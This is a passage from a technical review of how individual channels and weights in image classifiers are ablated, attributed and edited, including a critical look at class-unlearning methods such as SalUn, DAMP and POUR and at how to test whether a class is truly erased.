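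Shapley values don't have this problem. The channel added first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Integrated gradients give the same result. If both channels rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient of the score with respect to each channel is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, which averages to 0.5.

Testing pairs would also reveal the redundancy, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and testing them could still miss evidence shared by three channels. Greedy ablation, which repeatedly removes the channel whose loss does the most additional damage, isn't reliable either. Removing either of the two channels alone does no damage, so greedy ablation starts with others.

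How a network is trained affects how redundant its channels are. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at every training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying the same information into several units, but that training gives no incentive for more copies than the dropout rate requires. Their experiments on handwritten digits partly fit this idea. Networks that had memorised random labels withstood the removal of roughly the same share of units as dropout had switched off in training, then deteriorated quickly. Networks trained on the correct labels stayed robust beyond that point.

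### Overall accuracy and accuracy per class

Morcos and colleagues measured each channel's selectivity with the same formula as UnAct's ρ, which compares the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all other classes. They then removed the channels one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, rose over the whole test set.

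Selective channels were no more important than the others. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels were also no more important in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The paper concludes that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm the network.

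In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals but measured the effect on each class separately. Their main example is an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Removing any one of more than half of the channels in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

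Both results can be right because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. If removing a channel lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class out of 365 and has no effect on the others, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. If removing a general-purpose channel lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. The general-purpose channel is about seven times as important by this measure, so we should expect selective channels to score low. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that removing selective channels tended to do little damage overall but considerable damage to the worst-affected class.

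This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which is hard to overlook. Differences between layers may explain part of the negative correlation there. Channels in deeper layers are more selective, but removing them does less damage, so pooling all the layers makes selective channels look unimportant.

The worst-affected class is also a biased measure, because among 365 classes a few will do worse by chance after any change. To control for this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues described a layer's activations using random axes, each a mix of all the channels, then removed one axis at a time and converted the result back to channels. Removing a channel did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random axis. The effect therefore isn't just noise, and information about particular classes is concentrated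 to some extent in individual channels.

Selectivity is an unreliable guide to which class depends most on a channel. The researchers trained a classifier on channels from three networks to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a channel, based on the channel's selectivity for each class. On two other networks, the classifier was right for 38% of the channels. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but most entries in a list of filters based on these predictions would be wrong.

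Removing groups of channels had a larger effect. When the researchers greedily removed the channels that mattered most for a class, that class lost about 28 points after the first five removals and more than 40 after the first ten. Removing random groups did almost no damage. *Selectivity considered harmful*, another follow-up study, confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues for single removals but found selectivity beneficial when it removed many units together. Redundancy could explain this difference.

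Ablation also doesn't show whether a network had to learn selective channels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. The networks didn't need selective units, and in some cases learning them made the networks worse. This is consistent with the class-specific damage, because a network that has learned to rely on a bed channel needs that channel, even if it could have learned to recognise bedrooms another way. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs.

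### Removing and keeping channels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a few channels are necessary for a class and whether they are sufficient. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place and ranked the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on a class in the training pictures. For "ski resort", the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

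The researchers then measured how well the network separated ski resorts from all other places on new pictures, with a score for which guessing gives 50%:

| Channels | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last row shows that 20 channels are enough to recognise most ski resorts. The same pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

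But classes share these channels. With 20 channels on each of 365 lists, the average channel is on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that best matched a human concept mattered to many classes, which makes sense for a concept like snow. A loss of 25 percentage points on each of ten other snowy places would be enough to explain the fall in overall accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6%.

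In a second experiment, the researchers removed channels from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. They chose the 20 channels whose active regions best matched the trees in the generated pictures. Removing them reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, and the parts of buildings behind the trees became visible. This result is stronger evidence for the selection than the ski resort test, because the researchers chose the channels by where they were active and tested them by what changed when they were removed. The list was incomplete, though, since nearly half of the tree area remained.

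Forcing channels to a high value could also add objects. Switching on 20 door channels produced a door on a wall, in a style that suited the building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of a channel therefore depends on the values of the other channels at the same position, and a result from one kind of picture may not hold for another.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou dealt with redundancy by calculating Shapley values for all of a network's filters at once, across all layers. These values divide the network's accuracy, or any other measure of its performance, among the filters. The main network was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, which is too many for the values to be computed exactly.

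The algorithm removes filters in random orders and records how much the accuracy falls at each step. Two shortcuts each reduced the work by about a factor of ten. Once the accuracy drops below a threshold, the algorithm treats the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. It also stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100 and concentrates on those near the cut-off.

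Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. However, the random filters came from the whole network, while those with the highest values tended to be in the early layers, whose filters nearly every class depends on. Random filters from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

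To find filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou measured each filter's contribution to the share of that class's pictures that the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing 40 filters was enough to severely damage recognition of carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells, while overall accuracy stayed the same. For these classes, removing the filters chosen by Shapley value generally did more damage than removing those chosen by single ablations, weight size or response strength.

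They also compared their method with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. For "carousel", removing the top ten filters left accuracy at 20% when the filters were ranked by Shapley values and 64% when they were ranked by conductance. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because they measure the effect of removals on accuracy, which is also what the test measures. Both methods needed a similar amount of computation.

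The method can also find filters that lower accuracy. In a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and the average over all groups from 84.9% to 91.7%. Performance on the original data fell only slightly.

### What a successful ablation proves

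If removing a set of channels hurts the network's performance on a class much more than removing matched random sets does, the network depends on those channels for that class. This conclusion applies only to the pictures and replacement value used in the test, and it doesn't show that the channels encode the class.

The pictures that most activated one of the critical filters for "dumbbell" showed people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include an arm. The filter seems to encode arms, but removing it makes the network worse at recognising dumbbells, which would also happen if it encoded dumbbells.

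Telling whether the filter encodes dumbbells or arms requires pictures that show one without the other, as with cows and grass. If the filter encodes arms, removing it should do little harm on pictures of dumbbells lying on the floor, and the filter should respond to arms that hold something else. A standard test set may contain too few such pictures to show a difference.

An ablation that barely changes the network's output is even harder to interpret. The removed channels may have nothing to do with the target, or other channels may supply the same information. The removed channels may also encode the target without the network using that information. Removing larger groups of channels can test for redundancy, but an ablation that measures only the network's output can't detect information the network doesn't use.

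### One channel, several targets

A list of filters for one target is less useful when the filters also serve other targets, as many do. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to see what a channel does for different classes. The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class score backwards through the network. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance back to the image. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contribute to the class score through that channel.

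Researchers usually find out what a channel stands for by collecting the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues' method instead collects the pictures on which the channel has the most relevance for a prediction, because a channel can activate strongly without affecting the answer. In one VGG-16, the pictures that most activated channel 361 and several others in the same late layer suggested that these channels respond to white strokes in general. The pictures with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels more specifically to detect the white strokes of written characters.

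The characters were watermarks on ImageNet pictures of safes, whistles, mops and other objects. The network used channel 361 to recognise these watermarks, which is an unwanted shortcut, but it also used the channel to recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. The paper therefore warns that pruning the channel could harm recognition of those classes, and suggests correcting its effect only for the classes with watermarks.

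The network depended on the watermark less than its relevance suggested. On a picture of a safe, the researchers set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The filters had helped the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network must also have recognised the safe by other features.

If a channel serves two unrelated targets, another option is to split it. Hesse and colleagues do this for channels such as the one that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They sort the channel's incoming weights into those that matter mainly for the first class ($W_1$), those that matter mainly for the second ($W_2$), and the rest ($W_0$). They then build three new channels, with the weights $W_0 + W_1$, $W_0 + W_2$ and $W_0$. The original channel is the sum of the first two minus the third:

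$$(W_0 + W_1) + (W_0 + W_2) - W_0 = W_0 + W_1 + W_2$$

The network's output stays the same, but each of the first two channels now responds mainly to one class. Across all the channels the researchers split in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the new channels reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class. On the other class, their average activation was slightly negative (−9% and −21%). Someone editing the network could try to remove the clock channel and keep the cauliflower channel. The experiments measured activations but did not test how this removal would affect accuracy on either class.

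Recent tools still tend to give each channel a single name. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe what a channel's most relevant pictures have in common. It named one VGG-16 channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but on a photograph of a cheeseburger, that channel was active on the French fries. A name based on a few example pictures can therefore be too narrow, and someone looking for food channels would have missed this one.

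### One target, many channels

A target can also be spread over many channels, as *Net2Vec* found for most of its concepts. Grouping channels that are active on the same pictures is not a reliable way to find them, because channels with similar activations can have different functions. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the correct class, while a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, these roles were nearly reversed. The fourth channel hardly mattered for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Removing all four as redundant copies of one "button" concept would have removed the evidence that separates these classes.

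Other methods treat a concept as a weighted combination of channels. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) adds a module to a trained classifier that learns ten such combinations for each class, without concept labels. For animals, these often correspond to parts such as ears or legs. The module must also reproduce the output of the classifier's next layer from its concepts, which makes the combinations more likely to contain what the classifier uses. More generally, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as any single number computed from the input, including a channel or a direction that combines several channels.

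Researchers can remove a direction without removing the channels. Suppose a concept raises two channels equally, and their values on a picture are 3 and 1. The part of the activation along the concept's direction is 2 in each channel. Subtracting it leaves 1 and −1. The difference between the channels is still 2, so any other information it carries survives, whereas zeroing both channels would destroy it.

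But after a ReLU, no channel can have the value −1, so this edit can also give the next layer inputs that never occurred in training. Setting the concept to its average strength is safer. If the part along the direction is 1.5 in each channel on an average picture, adding it to the remaining 1 and −1 gives 2.5 and 0.5, which are both possible values. The appropriate comparison is to remove a random direction in the same layer, scaled so that its removal changes the activations by about as much.

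## Whether the choice of weights matters, and whether the target is erased

A method that edits selected parameters can reduce accuracy on a target to zero even if it selects the wrong parameters and leaves the information about the target in place. Repeating the edit with a random selection of the same size, like the random channels in an ablation test, checks whether the selection matters. Training a simple classifier to predict the target from the edited network's internal features checks whether the information remains. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, applied both checks to SalUn, a widely used unlearning method that selects individual weights by their gradients.

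### Three masks, one training procedure

SalUn starts from the loss, a number that rises as the network's answers get worse. For every weight in the network, it calculates the gradient of the loss on pictures of the unwanted class, then selects the half of the weights with the largest absolute gradients. Next, it gives the pictures of the unwanted class wrong labels and trains the network on them, together with correctly labelled pictures of the other classes. Only the selected weights may change:

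$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, η is the size of the training step, and L is the loss on both groups of pictures. The mask m is 1 for every selected weight and 0 for the others. It limits which weights training can change but doesn't change the training objective.

Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. They made ResNet-18 networks forget ten classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one class at a time, with three random seeds. All three versions started from the same trained network and used the same loss, learning rate and number of epochs, so only the mask could cause a difference in results. For reference, they also retrained networks from scratch without the forgotten class.

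They tested the features just before the final layer in two ways. The first was a linear probe trained on labelled pictures of all classes, including the forgotten one. The second, prototype recovery, needs only five labelled pictures of the forgotten class. It averages their features and assigns each new picture to the class with the nearest average.

To test whether two masks were equivalent, Habbati and colleagues chose a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and checked whether the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. A nonsignificant result wouldn't have shown equivalence, because the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference.

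The table shows how many pictures of the forgotten class prototype recovery identified.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the three unlearned networks were equivalent within the margin. They never predicted the forgotten class, yet five labelled pictures were enough to recover it almost as well as before unlearning. Recovery was worse from the retrained networks, but the exact size of the gap is less certain because they had 40 epochs of training and the original networks had 182.

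On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery varied too much between classes and seeds to show whether the masks differ or are equivalent. Recovery of the maple tree without a mask, for example, was 12.8% with one seed and 56.8% with another. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

The linear probe varies much less, and its results for the three versions were equivalent on both datasets, with differences of at most 0.6 points. After SalUn, it recognised 98.0% of the forgotten pictures on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on CIFAR-100. But it also recognised 91.8% and 87.4% in networks retrained without the class. Features learned from horses and deer are apparently good enough to distinguish cats once the probe is trained on labelled cats. A high probe result therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed, and it has to be compared with the result for a retrained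 network. On CIFAR-10, the probe missed 8.2% of the pictures after retraining but only 2.0% after SalUn.

The wrong labels may have helped the class survive. According to the paper, SalUn draws them at random. But on CIFAR-10, the most common wrong answer for each forgotten class was always the next class in the dataset's order, whichever mask the researchers used. Airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the features, but a fixed shift of the labels seems more likely, since automobiles don't look like birds. Training on shifted labels teaches a network to rename a class, which it can do without losing any features. The comparison between masks would still be fair, but recovery might be lower with truly random labels.

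### How specific SalUn's weights are

Habbati and colleagues also asked whether SalUn selects different weights for different classes. They measured the overlap between two masks with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks that each contain half of the weights share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so their index is 1/3. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an average index of 0.397.

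The paper converts this into a "specificity index", which measures how far the overlap exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{0.397 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 0.096$$

The index was 0.107 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the masks are only weakly specific to a class and overlap heavily. They add that the mask for a class overlaps just as much with a mask computed from the retained pictures (0.395).

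The name of the index is misleading, and the numbers don't support the claim of heavy overlap. The index would be 1 if SalUn selected the same weights for every class and 0 if the masks for different classes were unrelated, so 0.096 is close to what unrelated masks would give. A Jaccard index of 0.397 means that two classes share about 57% of their selected weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

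Low overlap doesn't prove that the masks are specific either, because masks made mostly of noise would also overlap little. Computing two masks for the same class from different pictures would distinguish these cases. The closest comparison in the paper uses the same pictures with scrambled labels, and those masks shared about 81% of their selected weights (an index of 0.674). So the masks depend strongly on the pictures. Habbati and colleagues caution that this comparison mixes the effect of the labels with that of the pictures, and it can't show whether the masks would stay similar for new pictures of the same class.

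SalUn's masks overlapped with independent random masks exactly as much as chance predicts, but so would any fixed mask, however well chosen. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests that SalUn's masks are indistinguishable from random ones.

The equivalence of the results doesn't depend on these overlaps. SalUn may well find weights specific to a class, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training those weights left the class as readable as training randomly chosen weights did.

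### Why the masks made no difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to the gradients being concentrated late in the network. On CIFAR-10, before any mask was applied, about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class lay in the last two of the network's four blocks and the classifier. They therefore think training acts on the same late part of the network whichever mask is used.

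However, the mask figures in the paper imply that those parts also hold about 94% of the weights, so 92% of the gradient is roughly what an even spread would produce. On CIFAR-100 the share was 81%, which is less than an even spread. SalUn's mask has 71% of its weights in the last block and a random mask has about 75%, so both leave around half of every large block free to change. This may be a simpler reason for the equivalence, because that much freedom may be plenty for learning a few wrong labels.

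Habbati and colleagues then tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the classifier, which left 24.8% of the weights trainable. If forgetting depended on the late layers, this should have prevented it. But accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in every run on both datasets. They accept that this contradicts part of their explanation. The evidence supports the first claim in their title less well than the second, which is that weight saliency doesn't explain the result.

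Freezing the late layers did change prototype recovery, which was 59.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.5% for SalUn. The linear probe gave almost the same result for both (92.2% and 92.5%). Training the late layers had scattered or moved the class enough that prototype recovery, with five pictures, could not find it, but the linear probe, with more pictures, still could. SalUn's 25.5% was the same as the retrained network's, so anyone who had used only prototype recovery would have concluded that the class was gone.

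### From single weights to channels

These results don't show that selecting channels with CAM is pointless. SalUn scores single weights by their effect on the loss, while CAM methods score whole channels by their effect on the target score. The larger difference is that SalUn then trains the selected weights until the network gives wrong answers, which can make up for a poor selection. When a researcher only prunes the selected channels, there is no such training, so the selection can matter a great deal for accuracy, as in the tench experiment by Xu and colleagues.

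Some methods fall between the two. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, select whole channels, reset their weights to random values and retrain only those weights on the retained pictures. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the absolute gradient of the loss, much like the product of gradient and activation in a channel's contribution. The simplest version of the method subtracts the score on the retained pictures from the score on the forgotten ones:

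$$\max(s^f - s^r,\ 0)$$

A channel's score is the average over its highest-scoring weights. The researchers select channels until these contain 30% of the network's parameters.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues forgot 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures rather than a class. A network retrained without those pictures still classified 86.32% of them correctly, so the aim wasn't an accuracy of zero. To measure side effects, they matched each forgotten picture with the most similar retained picture of the same class and checked accuracy on these neighbours. They report that taking the retained pictures into account reduced the damage to accuracy on the neighbours in all eleven settings. So the choice of weights may affect what an edit harms, even where it doesn't affect what can be recovered.

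A researcher could run both checks on channels selected with CAM in one experiment. They would prune the selected channels in one copy of the network and equally active random channels in other copies, without further training. They would then train a linear probe for the target on each copy and on a retrained network. If the probe worked equally well after both kinds of pruning, selecting channels with CAM would have done nothing to erase the target, even if accuracy had dropped to zero only after the selected channels were pruned. The tench experiment measured only accuracy.

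The probe should read several layers, because pruning a late layer leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more complex classifier might still find a target that a linear one can't.

### Suppressing an answer

In the earlier baldness example, lowering every output hid the attribute without removing it. Lowering the bias that the final layer adds to a class's score can hide a whole class in the same way.

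*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* found strongly lowered biases in several existing methods. It also includes a deliberately superficial method, logit masking, which changes no weights and sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity whenever the network runs. The table compares logit masking with the paper's own method, DAMP, for ResNet-18 networks made to forget one CIFAR-10 class.

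| Method | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 85.96% | 0% |
| Logit masking | 86.82% | 0% |
| DAMP | 86.20% | 0% |

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer DAMP to a method that erases nothing.

Another experiment in the same paper made a small convolutional network forget CIFAR-10 classes one after another. Accuracy on airplanes was 0% after SalUn removed "airplane". After SalUn also removed "automobile", accuracy on automobiles was 0%, but the average over both classes was 45.7%, so the network must have recognised about 91% of the airplanes again. Either the features for airplanes had survived the first round, or the second round trained the network on correctly labelled airplanes. With DAMP, accuracy on both classes stayed at 0%.

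### Removing a direction instead of selecting weights

At each of five stages in the network, DAMP takes the forgotten class's average input to the next layer and subtracts the part that a weighted sum of the retained classes' averages can reproduce.

Suppose that three channels respond to grass, edges and cow faces. The averages are (2, 1, 3) for cows, (2, 1, 0) for horses and (0, 2, 0) for boats. Horses and boats account for the first two numbers, which leaves (0, 0, 3) for cows. Scaled to length 1, this is the direction q = (0, 0, 1). DAMP then changes the next layer's weights W so that they respond less to this direction:

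$$W' = W(I - \alpha\, q q^\top)$$

With α = 1, the cow-face channel has no effect on the next layer. In a real network, q usually mixes many channels, so the edit can weaken a combination of them without completely removing the effect of any one. The average horse and the average boat produce the same output as before, because q is at right angles to both. The value of α increases with depth and with how well a linear probe separates the forgotten class from the rest at that stage, so the early layers change least.

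To evaluate the edit, the paper trains linear probes at each layer and calculates the method's "selectivity", which here describes the edit rather than a channel. Selectivity is the drop in the probe's ability to separate the forgotten class from the others, minus the drop in its accuracy on the retained classes. Logit masking correctly scores zero because it doesn't change the features. DAMP came closer to the retrained network than the other methods did.

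This is better evidence than accuracy, but it comes from a single random seed, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. DAMP also assumes that the average describes a class well. If cows vary in ways that the average doesn't show, a probe could use those differences after the edit. When the small network was edited to forget 5% of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.78% to 34.68%.

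For a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, the researchers raised every α by 3, which does more than remove the forgotten direction. At α = 1 the layer no longer responds to that direction, but at α = 3.5 it responds with −2.5 times its original strength. This gives the network a strong signal against the class, and the network must still detect the class to produce that signal.

### POUR and the empty place in the middle

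Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, also remove a direction, but choose it from a theory about the last layer. In networks trained for a long time, the pictures of each class tend to gather around one point in the space of features. These points end up equally far apart, and the classifier's weights for each class point towards that class. This is known as neural collapse. With three classes, the directions form angles of 120 degrees, for example

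$$\text{cow} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{horse} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{boat} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The simpler version of the method, POUR-P, removes the direction of the forgotten class's weights w from the features:

$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Removing "cow" sets the first coordinate to zero. Horses are then at (0, 0.87) and boats at (0, −0.87), in opposite directions. Le and colleagues prove that the remaining classes are always equally spaced after the projection, however many there are. Cows land at (0, 0), where the scores for horse and boat are equal. Le and colleagues call this complete forgetting, because the network can only guess among the retained classes.

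But the cows are still easy to find, because they now lie at the midpoint between horses and boats, where there is no other class. Prototype recovery would identify them from a few labelled pictures, and so would a linear probe with one output per class. The probe could give "cow" a constant score of 0.4 and use the second coordinate as the score for "horse" and its negative as the score for "boat". Cows would then get 0.4 for "cow" and 0 for the others, while horses would get 0.87 for "horse". This works better the closer the network is to perfect neural collapse. The proof therefore shows only that the existing classifier can't use the information, which is still there.

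POUR-P also leaves the feature extractor, the part of the network before the classifier, unchanged. The second version, POUR-D, trains the extractor on pictures of the forgotten class until its features match the projected ones. Le and colleagues measured how similar the resulting features were to those of a retrained network, on both forgotten and retained pictures, and combined the two similarities into one score between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D scored 0.47, and the original network, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.42. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.65 and the original network 0.68.

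POUR-D had the best score among the methods that used only pictures of the forgotten class. But its features were hardly closer to those of a retrained network than before the edit, and on CIFAR-100 they were slightly further away. POUR-D does much better on a second version of the score (0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.84 for the retrained network). This version compares features with those of the original network instead of the retrained one, and it counts any change to the features of the forgotten class as forgetting, even if they are only scrambled.

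### Heatmaps as evidence of forgetting

Le and colleagues also use Grad-CAM to show that their method works. They used POUR-P to remove the class "adipose" (fatty tissue) from a vision transformer trained on microscope pictures of tissue. The heatmap for adipose then vanished, while the heatmaps for three other tissue types remained clear. They take this as a sign that the unlearning had spread from the classifier into the rest of the network.

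It can't have done, because POUR-P doesn't change the rest of the network. The heatmap vanishes for a different reason. If z contains the features and the projection uses the class's own weights w, the score after the edit, apart from the bias, is

$$y = w^\top P z = 0$$

for every picture, since P removes exactly the direction that w measures. A score that never changes has a gradient of zero everywhere. All of Grad-CAM's channel weights are therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank whatever the features contain. Setting the class's weights in the final layer to zero would have the same effect.

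Lowering the bias subtracts a constant from the score, which doesn't affect the gradient, so the heatmap for the score before the softmax stays the same even if the network never predicts the class again. Both edits leave the features unchanged and reduce accuracy on the class to zero, but only the previous one produces a blank heatmap.

Even when an edit does change the features, the heatmap is ambiguous. Suppose someone prunes the channels that respond to cow faces, and the heatmap for "cow" moves from the head to the legs. The network may now be recognising cows by their legs. The heatmap's brightness is also unreliable, because most software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, so it can look as bright as before even if the score barely responds to the picture.

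A heatmap is also drawn for a particular output, and after unlearning, the old output for the class is the part of the network most likely to have changed. It would be more useful to train a new linear probe for the forgotten class on the edited features and draw the heatmap for the probe's score. This heatmap could suggest where any remaining information comes from, but determining whether any remains requires comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a retrained network.
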